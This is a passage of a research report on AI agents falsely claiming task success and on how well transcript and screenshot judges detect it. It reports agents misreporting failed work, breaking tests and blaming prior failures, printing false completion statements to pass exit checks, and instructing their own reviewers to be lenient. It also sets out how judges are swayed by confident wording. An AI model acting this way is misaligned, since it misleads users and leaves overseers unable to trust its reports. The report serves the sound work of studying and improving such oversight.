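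In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new machines. The script printed errors, but the agent reported that the job was done. Greenblatt found the problem when he tried to use the machines, and it then turned out that the agent knew the script had failed. A judge who read only the report would have had no reason to look for the errors, which were visible in the transcript.

Greenblatt also tried to stop agents from quitting early. His software let an agent exit only after it printed a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and worked through a checklist. Agents sometimes printed the statement when it was false. The software was in effect grading the final message, so agents could pass without doing the work.

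These observations come from one person, Greenblatt, who gives few counts. He works on unusually hard tasks that are slow to check, and he often leaves agents to run for long periods without supervision. He expects fewer of these problems when people work closely with an agent on ordinary programming. Other users report similar behaviour in the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. One says that several times a week Opus 4.6 breaks a test and then claims, almost always without checking, that the test was already failing.

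### Reviewers that believe the write-up

Greenblatt found that having a second copy of the model review the work helped, particularly when he told the reviewer to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions. On fairly straightforward cases, the reviewers gave a reasonable picture. But agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. Reviewers were also much more likely to miss cheating when he didn't tell them what kind to look for, and a few missed it even when he did, because the agent's write-up had convinced them.

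The reviewers' ratings could be poorly related to real progress, partly because runs in which the agent cheated accomplished less but looked better. Ratings also seemed to become less accurate when the agents had used periodic reviews to decide what to work on next. This resembles training, where a judge's opinions shape the work it later assesses.

These reviewers can see the work itself, so a lack of information cannot fully explain their mistakes. Ghafouri's result on misreported values and Mohammadi's on invented promises fit the same pattern, in which a judge has the evidence but accepts the agent's version of it. Giving the judge the full transcript instead of the final message also gives it many more pages of the agent's own prose. Greenblatt estimates that prompts and reviews tailored to particular problems fixed about 80% of one problem and about 50% of another, and that tailoring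 them took human judgement.

### Whether training is the cause

Greenblatt attributes the behaviour mainly to poor incentives in reinforcement learning, which arise from how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. He suspects that training rewarded agents for skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious, and for not mentioning that they had done so. His report contains no training experiment to test this hypothesis, and he marks the more specific parts of the hypothesis as guesses. He considers other causes, such as penalties for long runs, the risk of running out of context, and lack of ability. He is unsure how much of the problem would remain if the incentives in current training environments were perfect.

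The notice recommending the report to LessWrong readers gave an informal version of Lang and colleagues' mathematical argument, and added that apparent success is usually easier to produce than real success. The argument explains why such behaviour could emerge, but an agent that was bad at assessing its own work would write many of the same overconfident reports. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog asked how to tell the two apart.

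Greenblatt's best evidence is that agents often admit the problem as soon as he asks whether they followed all the instructions, which suggests that they had the information. Asking is an imperfect test, though, because, as he notes, agents sometimes take a request to look for issues as a sign that there must be one. Agents also don't always admit the problem. Another commenter quotes Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a paper with Claude's help. Claude altered a plot to make it look smooth, but reported no mistakes when Schwartz asked it to double-check.

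One reply offers some experimental support for the hypothesis. It describes a word game in which pairs of words must form common phrases. During training, a model could fool the reward model by stressing how common its phrases were, even when they weren't, and it usually did not mention this in its reasoning. This is a toy setting, but the reward depends on the model's claims about its own work, as in the mechanism Greenblatt proposes.

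The most substantial pushback came from an employee of an AI company, who accepted the observations but thought the report gave too little credit to the fact that current models do not scheme against their developers or strategically hide their mistakes, and generally own up when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including that models generally own up. He was less sure that models never work out how training will score them and act accordingly, and thought that some OpenAI models, perhaps older ones, had done so fairly competently.

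Reports on later models are mixed and mostly second-hand. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date by a wide margin. Greenblatt guessed from the published documents that the model oversold its work less than its predecessors but was not a huge improvement on the problems he had described. He pointed out that when Anthropic gave it impossible tasks and clear instructions not to cheat, it still cheated about 20% of the time, much like earlier models. A LessWrong commenter noted that Anthropic claimed progress on many of the behaviours in Greenblatt's report when it announced Claude Opus 4.7. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview was mocked by Greenblatt and Kokotajlo* cites ten pages on Mythos Preview's misalignment in the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic's published safety document for that model, and describes them as similar in spirit to Greenblatt's account.

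Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced on comparable tasks within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts disagree and no program can verify the answer.

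## How accurate judges are when they read the whole transcript

A full transcript helps a judge only if the judge finds the errors in it and gives them more weight than the agent's own account. Published accuracy figures range from near-perfect to little better than chance, largely because researchers gave judges quite different tasks.

### From log to verdict

Before a judge can read a run, a developer must turn its log into text. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) offers two formats: a numbered list of tool calls with their results, and a longer version that adds the agent's thoughts. Raw logs are far longer than either. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gave judges logs in the structured format that monitoring software records. Research runs averaged about 287,000 tokens and software-repair runs about 617,000. Three of the eight judge models could not accept the software-repair runs.

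Developers often shorten the record. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) compresses the history at several levels of detail, then checks each step for conflicts with the instructions, earlier events or tool outputs. Cutting every tool result at a fixed length is simpler, but a judge that reads only the first 300 characters of a long eligibility record might miss the authorised €108.

The judge can assess the run in one call or in many. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a single call labels every step of a run, which may have hundreds, and matches each step to one of tens of subgoals. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate call for each step and shows the judge only what the agent had seen by then and what it did next. This works while the agent is still running, but the judge can't see how a doubtful step turned out. It also costs more, because the judge reads about as many tokens as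 the agent did, before any caching discount.

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) grades agents one goal at a time. Someone writes a list of short statements for each task, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and the judge decides from the log whether each one is true. The judge answers each question several times, and the majority answer is used.

A judge can also compare two runs and pick the better one, but its choice may depend on the order in which it sees them. KC tested a 7-billion-parameter judge on pairs of English texts. The judge chose the better text 81.5% of the time, but gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of pairs. KC also describes nine ways to damage an agent's transcript, such as changing an argument or inserting a call to a tool that does not exist, but reports results only for ordinary text.

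### Claims of success that the database contradicts

The largest study of transcript judges and false success is *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026). Advani collected 9,876 agent runs, spanning eight model families, from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's state checks had marked 1,730 of them as failures.

Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for phrases that signal a claim of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been", and phrases that signal an admission of failure or a handover, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human agent". Messages with only completion phrases count as false successes, and those with only admission or handover phrases count as honest failures. Advani labelled messages with both kinds or neither as ambiguous.

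| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The 616 false successes make up about 6% of all runs. As a share of each model's failures, they ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

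In the telecom tasks, the simulated user can inspect the device's state and so notice a false claim. This may explain the low rate there, but Advani presents it only as a hypothesis. The evidence is just 15 false successes in one domain, which may differ from the others in many ways.

The phrase search doesn't cover the tool calls, so a run counts as a false success if the agent cancels the wrong order and truthfully reports a cancellation. A human reviewer agreed with the labels on 91.5% of 200 failed runs, but the reviewer was classifying how the agent closed the run, not why it had failed. The false-success category therefore probably includes both agents that claimed work they never did and agents that did the wrong work and reported it accurately.

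AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in email, payment, shopping and other personal apps, avoids this reliance on wording because its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani found 1,879 failed runs with one of these entries, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the agent had written "success". This figure excludes two agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished, as well as runs that ended without an entry. The two remaining designs produced 1,042 runs with no entry. If all of these failed, false successes would be about 49% of failures. Still, 71% of the 2,014 "success" entries from these two designs were false. The agents ran on old models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

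### Five judges and six prompts

Advani then gave transcripts from tau2-bench to five judge models and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Each judge answered yes or no with a confidence between 0 and 1. Advani converted these answers into failure scores, so a "yes" with confidence 0.9 became 0.1 and a "no" with the same confidence became 0.9. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing roughly 95 false successes from roughly 105 real ones, where 0.5 is chance.

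| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Transcript without the closing message | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Full transcript and a five-point checklist | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| User requests and tool records only | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
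| Full transcript, to review turn by turn | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Full transcript and the benchmark's task specification | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.53 | not tested | not tested |

With samples this small, each figure has a standard error of about 0.04. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 is clearly above chance, and most differences between prompts could be noise. Removing the closing message raised four judges' scores, but by 0.08 at most. Even when Advani removed all of the agent's prose, no judge scored above 0.61, so confident language cannot be the only reason for the poor results.

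Judges get the most information when they are given the task specification, which lists the expected actions, so they could compare those with the tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63 with the specification, about the same as without the closing message. From this, Advani concludes that judges have the information they need and fail to use it. The conclusion is reasonable, but the judges may not have seen all the evidence. Advani cut tool results to 300 characters for the text classifiers described below, and may have cut them for the judges too.

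Four of the five judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and the agents include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are newer than any of the judges. The newest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did best. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well the strongest models of late 2026 would judge, but they are relevant to developers who use a cheap or older judge for a newer agent.

### How far confident wording misleads a judge

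Advani's explanation is that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent finished. On average, three of the judges gave honest failures a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs whose closing message claimed success. Across all the judges and the five main prompts, the AUROC for telling false successes from honest failures was 0.18 to 0.30, so the judges usually scored the honest failure as worse.

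Even a good judge would score failed runs somewhat lower when the agent admits failure than when it claims success, since an admission is strong evidence of failure. Both kinds of run failed, so ranking one above the other is not an error in a pass-or-fail test. In reinforcement learning, though, that ranking would give the agent the same incentive to make false claims as it would have under a judge that reads only the final message, even though these judges read the whole transcript.

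Advani tested the effect of confident wording more directly by having GPT-4o rewrite only the closing message of 50 honest failures so that it confidently reported success. On the 45 runs with explicit signs of failure, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 (24%). So confident wording alone can change a verdict, although in this test it usually did not.

On AppWorld, the judges saw the sequence of API calls without arguments or results, and some also saw the task. The best AUROC was 0.54. Advani attributes this to judges taking a long series of actions as a sign of success. The run lengths only partly support this explanation. On the hardest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made more calls than agents that admitted failure (51 versus 34), but on the easiest tasks they made fewer (23 versus 37).

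The larger problem is that the comparison includes no successful runs. Advani asked the AppWorld judges whether the agent had completed its task in 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, and the correct answer was "no" for all 200. A perfect judge would give them all about the same score and have an AUROC of about 0.5, so the figure of 0.54 doesn't measure how accurate the judges were.

### Cheap text classifiers

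Advani also trained classifiers that count words and pairs of words, giving more weight to those that are rare across runs. On tau2-bench tasks not in the training data, a logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.85 and a model built from decision trees reached 0.83. A neural network with 184 million parameters also reached 0.83. The decision-tree model takes about a millisecond per prediction, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

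These classifiers transferred well to agents based on unfamiliar models (0.90 to 0.91) but poorly between the airline and retail domains (0.66 to 0.70). Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind of run from the new domain raised the logistic regression's score to 0.83.

Part of this success may come from the labelling method. Advani selected false successes by the phrases in their closing messages but did not filter the real successes this way, so recognising the phrases helps a classifier tell the two apart. "Has been" and "successfully" are among the decision-tree model's most influential features. Advani found that removing the 30 strongest features lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and that a classifier trained without the closing messages did almost as well. However, the first check, and apparently the second, split the runs at random, so the same tasks can appear in both training and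 testing. A classifier could then score well by learning which tasks agents tend to fail. A better test would compare the false successes only with real successes whose closing messages also contain the phrases.

Advani's comparison for human review is less fair to the judge. If the system flags 10% of runs, the decision-tree model catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. The precision figures, 50% and 58%, show that these results come from different mixtures of runs. The share of false successes in a set equals the flag rate times precision, divided by recall:

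- Classifier: 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72 ≈ 7%
- Judge: 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13 ≈ 45%

When 45% of runs are false successes, a system that flags 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is correct. AUROC does not depend on the share of runs that are false successes, so the AUROC figures of 0.83 and 0.64 are the better comparison. The classifier still does better on AUROC, but by a smaller margin than the headline claim that it catches four to eight times as many false successes.

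The classifier for AppWorld reached 0.95 using only the sequence of API calls, but it had a different task, which was to predict whether a failed agent had written "success" or "fail". An operator can read that entry directly but still needs to know whether a "success" entry is true.

Advani recommends the classifiers for choosing which runs a person should review, not for automatic decisions. They would make a poor training reward, since an agent could learn to avoid the telltale words. In the rewriting test, the decision-tree model flagged only 10 of the 50 runs, though all 50 contained a false claim after the change.

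### Finding the faulty step

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures whether judges can say where a run went wrong. For the benchmark, people labeled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. Neutral steps include reasonable exploration that made little progress. Pairs of annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.77.

Of the 20 judges tested, the best was Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning turned on, which matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps. It identified the first error correctly, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. The other commercial models matched 70% to 78% of labels, and the open models 35% to 69%. A judge that labelled every step "correct" would score about 63%, based on the share of correct steps in the dataset, which is better than most of the open models did. The strongest judges tended to label too many steps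 correct, often including neutral ones.

Training can improve step accuracy. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the labelled runs, and its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%.

Pisupati and colleagues instead had judges flag faulty steps in customer-service and data-science runs, then asked experienced annotators to check the flags. The table gives the results by judge, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

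| Judge | Flags checked | Right step, sound explanation | Right step, poor explanation | No error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

The paper's summary gives slightly higher figures for the strongest judge, about 88% for the location and 65% for the explanation. Extra reasoning made the same model much more accurate with about the same number of flags. Qwen3 looks equally precise, but annotators confirmed the location of only 216 of its flags, compared with 362 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, so it missed many real errors. The annotators checked only flagged steps, so the number of errors that every judge missed is unknown. They also read the judge's explanation before deciding, so a persuasive explanation may have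 influenced them.

The hardest version of the task is to name the one step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, to test this. It defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The paper compares giving the judge the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time until it reports a mistake, and repeatedly asking it which half of the remaining log contains the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Even the three experts who labeled the data, which took about 84 hours, were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

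Later methods do better. *DeFA* (2026), which makes about nine model calls per run, finds the step in 52.7% of Who&When cases. Its newer judge model, GLM-5.2, may account for part of the gain, since other recent methods reach up to 43.5% with that model.

Deshpande and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the judge had to list every error in a run and give its type and location. People had marked 841 errors in 148 runs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on research tasks and 5% on software repair. It found 55% of the error locations on the research tasks, so much of the difficulty was in naming the error type. The exact type may not matter for a training reward, and if so, the 18% score exaggerates the judge's weakness.

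### Longer transcripts

Judges usually do worse on longer runs. *DeFA* finds the decisive step in 45.8% of Who&When runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. Part of the drop is inevitable because longer runs have more steps to choose from, and 17.2% is still far better than random guessing, which would be right less than 3% of the time.

In *TRAIL*, judges tended to find a smaller share of error locations when the input was longer (correlation −0.38). In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy did not fall steadily with length on automatically generated systems, where few runs exceed 2,000 tokens. On a hand-built system with much longer runs, the judge had particular difficulty finding the exact step. The paper attributes this to irrelevant material diluting the signal.

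Choosing between two whole runs also gets harder as the runs get longer. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of tool-using runs, many differing only subtly in quality, and report that accuracy fell sharply on long ones. Comparing runs is closer to what a training reward needs than finding errors is, because the judge only has to rank the runs.

One reason is that a step may be wrong only because of something much earlier in the transcript. In the refund example, the customer might ask for store credit at the start, and the agent might refund her card 60 steps later. The refund looks correct unless the judge takes her request into account.

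None of these results isolates the effect of length, since long runs also tend to come from harder tasks. In three of the four datasets that Fan and colleagues used, failed runs were longer than successful ones. A researcher could separate length from difficulty by padding a run with harmless steps and grading both versions. One of KC's nine changes does this, though to test whether judges prefer longer runs.

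### Why planted faults are easier to find

The judge that Mohammadi told to check each step caught every planted fault that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms. It has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than some of the models that barely beat chance in Advani's study. The two results are compatible because the judges had different tasks.

Mohammadi's judge had a written procedure and could check it line by line, for example by confirming that the eligibility call came before the refund. Advani's judges had to decide whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted, which in tau2-bench means reaching one particular final state. An agent that moves a passenger to the wrong flight may follow every rule, get a confirmation from the booking tool and report it accurately. No single line of the transcript is wrong, so the judge can find the mistake only by working out which flight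 the user asked for. Advani's results suggest that these judges struggled even when they had the task specification and knew the expected actions.

Mohammadi compared each faulty run with its own clean original, while Advani compared runs from different tasks and agents, so a judge had to find the failures among many unrelated differences. Advani's labels are also less certain. Mohammadi knew exactly what was wrong with every run, but a benchmark sometimes fails good work, as one did when Claude found a loophole in an airline's policy. A judge that correctly passes such a run is scored as wrong.

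The two studies agree more closely when the faults are similar. Mohammadi's judge missed most invented promises and about half of the failures that a real agent produced on its own. To catch them, the judge had to compare the agent's reply with the work it had done, which is closer to Advani's task than looking for a missing call.

Developers can therefore expect a transcript judge to be more accurate when it checks explicit rules than when it decides whether the user got the right result. Chong and colleagues' method breaks the question about the result into several explicit checks, but it requires writing subgoals for every task. To find out how much the type of fault matters, a researcher could plant single faults in successful tau2-bench runs and give those runs to the judges that Advani tested. If the judges caught the planted faults, their earlier poor scores would come from the kind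 of failure, not from the length or style of the transcripts.

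## Judging web agents from the last or selected screenshots

A web agent's text record shows little of what happened, so its judge usually gets screenshots too. A long run can produce more than 100 of them. To keep the input short, developers often show the judge only the last screenshot, the last few or a selection.

### Why the grader gets pictures

A state check works on a simulated shop because the developer owns the database, but on Amazon or an airline's website, nobody outside the company can query the records. The tasks in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) were also too diverse to write a state check for each one, so a model judge provides the reward.

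Comparing the agent's answer with a stored one stops working when the site changes. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes 643 tasks on 15 live websites, and only 22.3% of the tasks had answers stable enough to serve as a fixed reference. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older dataset, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions.

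Fixed rules also reject good work on sites that never change. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WebArena, whose websites run on the researchers' own servers. The agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The official rule accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gives the name in a full sentence fails.

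### One screenshot and a list of actions

*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first general judges for web agents. The judge received the user's request, the list of actions, the agent's reply and the last screenshot. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-4V took the screenshot as input. In another, a smaller model described the screenshot in words, and a language model used the description to judge the run. On WebArena, GPT-4V's verdicts matched those of the benchmark's own rules on 80.6% of runs, and the version with descriptions and GPT-4 matched on 82.1%.

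These figures are less impressive than they look, because the agent succeeded on only about 15% of the tasks, and a judge that marked every run a failure would have agreed with the rules about 85% of the time. The Android results are better evidence, because people labelled the runs and some were human demonstrations, most of which succeeded. On the Android runs, the judges built on GPT-4V, GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral matched the labels 90% to 93% of the time.

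Pan and colleagues also used the judge to decide when the WebArena agent should reflect on a failure and try again. With GPT-4V as judge, this raised the agent's success rate from roughly 16% to 20%, a relative gain of 29%. The judge's most harmful error was failing a successful run, because the agent then redid a task it had already completed and nearly always failed the second time. When the judge passed a failed run, the agent only lost the chance to retry. In training, passing a failed run is the worse error, because the run becomes an example to imitate.

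The researchers left out earlier screenshots because preliminary tests showed no benefit from including them, which they attributed to models' difficulty with long inputs at the time. That was reasonable for 2024 models, but most later designs have kept more images.

### The last few screenshots

The WebVoyager evaluator gives GPT-4V the task, the agent's final answer and the last *k* screenshots. WebVoyager compared GPT-4V's verdicts with human labels on 300 tasks for several values of *k*.

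| Screenshots shown | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa | Share of runs the judge passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 75.3% | 0.51 | 47.7% |
| Last 2 | 79.7% | 0.59 | 55.3% |
| Last 3 | 81.3% | 0.62 | 54.3% |
| All | 85.3% | 0.70 | 58.3% |

When the judge saw every screenshot, it agreed with the human labels about as well as the annotators had agreed with one another before discussing their differences (a kappa of 0.70). When it saw only the last one, it passed fewer runs, probably because the evidence for some successes was on earlier pages. The agents could take at most 15 steps, though, so even the full sequence of screenshots was short.

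Later projects kept the WebVoyager benchmark but changed which screenshots the judge sees. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) shows GPT-4o the last 15 screenshots. *Surfer 2* (2025) uses the last five and takes a majority vote of three GPT-4o calls. WebVoyager scores from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable. Scores also depend on the judge model. The GPT-4V agent from He and colleagues had a success rate of 55.1% with Claude 3 Opus as judge and 63.0% with GPT-4o, and each of the three judge models gave its highest rating to the agent built on that same model.

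Under the evaluator's prompt, the judge should also trust a screenshot over the answer when they conflict, and believe the answer when it includes something no screenshot shows. An agent can therefore invent a detail and get credit for it if none of the screenshots disproves it, which is easier when the judge sees fewer of them.

*WebGym* (2026) has the opposite rule: its judge must fail an answer unless the screenshots support every claim in it, and is told in its prompt that the agent is quite likely to make things up. This removes the reward for making things up, but it also fails honest runs whenever the evidence is missing from the screenshots. *RMSWeb* (2026) reports this problem with the judge that comes with Fara, a family of browser agents. That judge keeps only a limited number of top-ranked screenshots, while the RMSWeb agent also reads the page's code and so can find facts that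 never appear in an image. The researchers reviewed the runs that this judge had failed and attributed only about 21% of its wrongful failures to bad reasoning. In the rest, the evidence was in the page code or in screenshots that the judge had overlooked or never received. The review covered only failed runs of the researchers' own agent, so it could raise that agent's score but not lower it.

Published WebVoyager scores have reached about 90%, and the lenient rule may be one reason. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) retested five models on an offline copy of the tasks, checking the pages they visited and the site's database. Their success rates were 12.8 to 33.1 points lower than their developers had reported on the live sites. The paper cites runs that looked successful although the cart was empty or the agent had never submitted the booking. Some of the drop may come from the offline copy or different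 test settings. Xue and colleagues found that scores are also high because many of the tasks are easy. A simple program that typed a query into Google and opened a result solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks.

### What the last page leaves out

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest black blazer in size M. The agent sorts the shop's blazers by price, then filters for black and M. Filtering resets the order to the default, "recommended", without any message. The agent opens the first result, a black blazer in M for €60, and reports it as the cheapest, although there is a €45 one further down the list.

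The last screenshot shows a black blazer, size M, €60, and would look the same if €60 really were the lowest price. Adding the list of actions makes a wrong judgment more likely, because the list includes a click on "price: low to high" and no sign that the setting was lost. Only the screenshot of the reloaded list shows the wrong order.

*VeriCUA* (2026) describes recorded runs with the same problem. In one, a phone agent had to choose a park, and its answer read well. A map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park, but two of three judges still passed the run. In another, the last screen showed cheap shoes, but the page's text structure showed that the agent had used a keyword search instead of the shop's category page, and that some prices were above the user's limit.

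Adding a second screenshot helps only with the final action. *StainFlow* (2026) tested a judge, based on the earlier project DigiRL, that looks at the last two screenshots and marks the run as incomplete if they are nearly identical. StainFlow reports that this judge can miss information the agent found earlier or changes the agent made before submitting a form, and that the judge is less accurate on long tasks. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) gives its judge the first and last screenshots, the text structure of the last page, and every action with the agent's reasoning. In the blazer example, that judge would still have to rely on the agent's own account of everything between the two screenshots.

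### How WebJudge chooses screenshots

Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to keep the important pages from the middle of a run without sending every page to the judge at once. Each of its three stages uses a model.

The first stage reads only the task and lists its key points, the requirements the task states explicitly. For the blazer, these would be black, size M and lowest price. The prompt treats words such as "cheapest" and "latest" as requirements to use the site's sorting or filtering tools.

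In the second stage, the model looks at each screenshot separately, along with the task and key points. It describes the page and scores it from 1 to 5 for how much it shows of the steps or evidence the task needs. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that score 3 or more. It would probably keep the reloaded list of blazers, which shows the colour and size filters applied. But the model doesn't compare a page with the one before it, so it could discard a page that matters only because something has disappeared from it.

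The third stage receives the task, the key points, the list of actions, and the retained screenshots with the reasons for keeping them. It returns success or failure under strict rules. For example, if the user wants cars from 2004 to 2012 and the agent sets the filter to 2001–2012, the run fails. A run also fails if the agent types all the requirements into a search box, because a text search cannot guarantee that every result meets them. These rules would catch the lost sorting order. They also mean that WebJudge partly grades the agent's route, so an agent could find the right car with the wrong filter and still fail.

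To test it, Xue and colleagues wrote Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people label the runs of six agents. The table gives each judge's agreement with those labels when every judge uses OpenAI's o4-mini. SeeAct does not return a final answer, so the WebVoyager evaluator cannot grade it.

| Agent | Success rate (human labels) | Pan and colleagues' judge, last screenshot | WebVoyager evaluator, all screenshots | WebJudge, selected screenshots |
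|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 79.7% | – | 85.3% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 85.7% | 80.3% | 86.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 86.0% | 79.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 84.3% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 68.0% | 74.3% | 82.3% |
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% | 83.7% |

WebJudge leads the last-screenshot judge by 0.6 to 5.6 points on the four weaker agents, and by 14.3 and 10.4 points on the two strongest. Xue and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the length of the runs, since Operator's often exceed 100 screenshots. On Operator's runs, agreement for both older judges fell markedly as the number of steps grew, while WebJudge's stayed fairly high up to 80 steps. Success rates may also contribute, because a judge that wrongly fails good runs makes more errors on an agent that succeeds 60% of the time than on one that succeeds 30% of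 the time.

The WebVoyager evaluator was given every screenshot but still did worse than the last-screenshot judge on three agents. Xue and colleagues attribute this to invented content in the agents' replies. For example, when a user asked for Nissans and Hondas near Kentwood, Michigan, Browser Use listed cars in Wisconsin and California as near Kentwood. WebJudge therefore ignores the reply.

WebJudge works from the task, the actions and the screenshots, so false claims in the agent's reply cannot mislead it, but it cannot detect them either. On the benchmark's task of finding the economy baggage allowance on Qatar Airways, for example, an agent that opens the right page and then tells the user the wrong weight could pass. The agreement figures do not reveal this weakness, because the human annotators worked from the same kinds of evidence. WebJudge measures how well the agent used the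 website, so a developer who wants to penalise false success needs another check on the reply.

WebJudge makes one call per screenshot and two more, so long runs are expensive to grade. Xue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to score the screenshots, which leaves two calls to a larger model per run. On the three agents whose runs were not in the training data, this version averaged 86.0% agreement, against 84.1% when o4-mini made every call.

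Another way to shorten the input is to replace the screenshots with written notes. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a model writes down what each screenshot shows, and the judge checks the answer's claims against all the notes. With the same judge model and the same runs, this agreed with people better than judging sequences of screenshots directly. The judge still cannot recover anything the notes leave out, which was also a weakness of Pan and colleagues' descriptions.

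### Testing the judges on the same runs

Lù and colleagues built AgentRewardBench to compare judges on a common set of labelled runs. It contains 1,302 runs by agents based on four models. The runs cover 351 tasks from five benchmarks, which involve shopping, forums, maps, office software and the open web. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning of each run. They recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused unintended side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. A second annotator labelled one agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the first about success on 89.3% of them.

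The researchers' own judge reads the agent's actions and reasoning, plus the last page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements that browsers produce for screen readers. The researchers also tested Pan and colleagues' judge, with GPT-4o in place of the original model, and a judge from the NNetNav project.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
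| The benchmarks' official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Pan and colleagues' judge, last screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| NNetNav, text summaries of how each page changed | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o, last page as accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o, last page as screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, last page as screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |

None of the 12 model judges exceeded 70% precision. The official rules were more precise but rejected 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful. The rules also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o on WebArena, although the experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%.

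To find out how much the last page contributed, Lù and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini four versions of the input.

| Last page shown as | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and accessibility tree | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Not shown | 60.7% | 73.9% |

The paper concludes that more information can distract the judge, but the gap between giving it one format and giving it both is small and comes from a single small model. In the last row, the judge saw no pages and lost only about four points of precision compared with the best version, so its verdicts must have depended mostly on the actions and the agent's own account of them.

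The judges' mistakes are consistent with this. In one run, the agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second item in the first row and wrote in its reasoning that this was correct, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, then stated that it had applied it, and the judge repeated the claim. In a third, the agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge wrongly reported that the agent had bought it.

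### Three wrong passes in ten

If a developer fine-tunes an agent on the runs that a judge with 70% precision accepts, about 30% of the examples show the agent failing the task, often while confidently claiming success.

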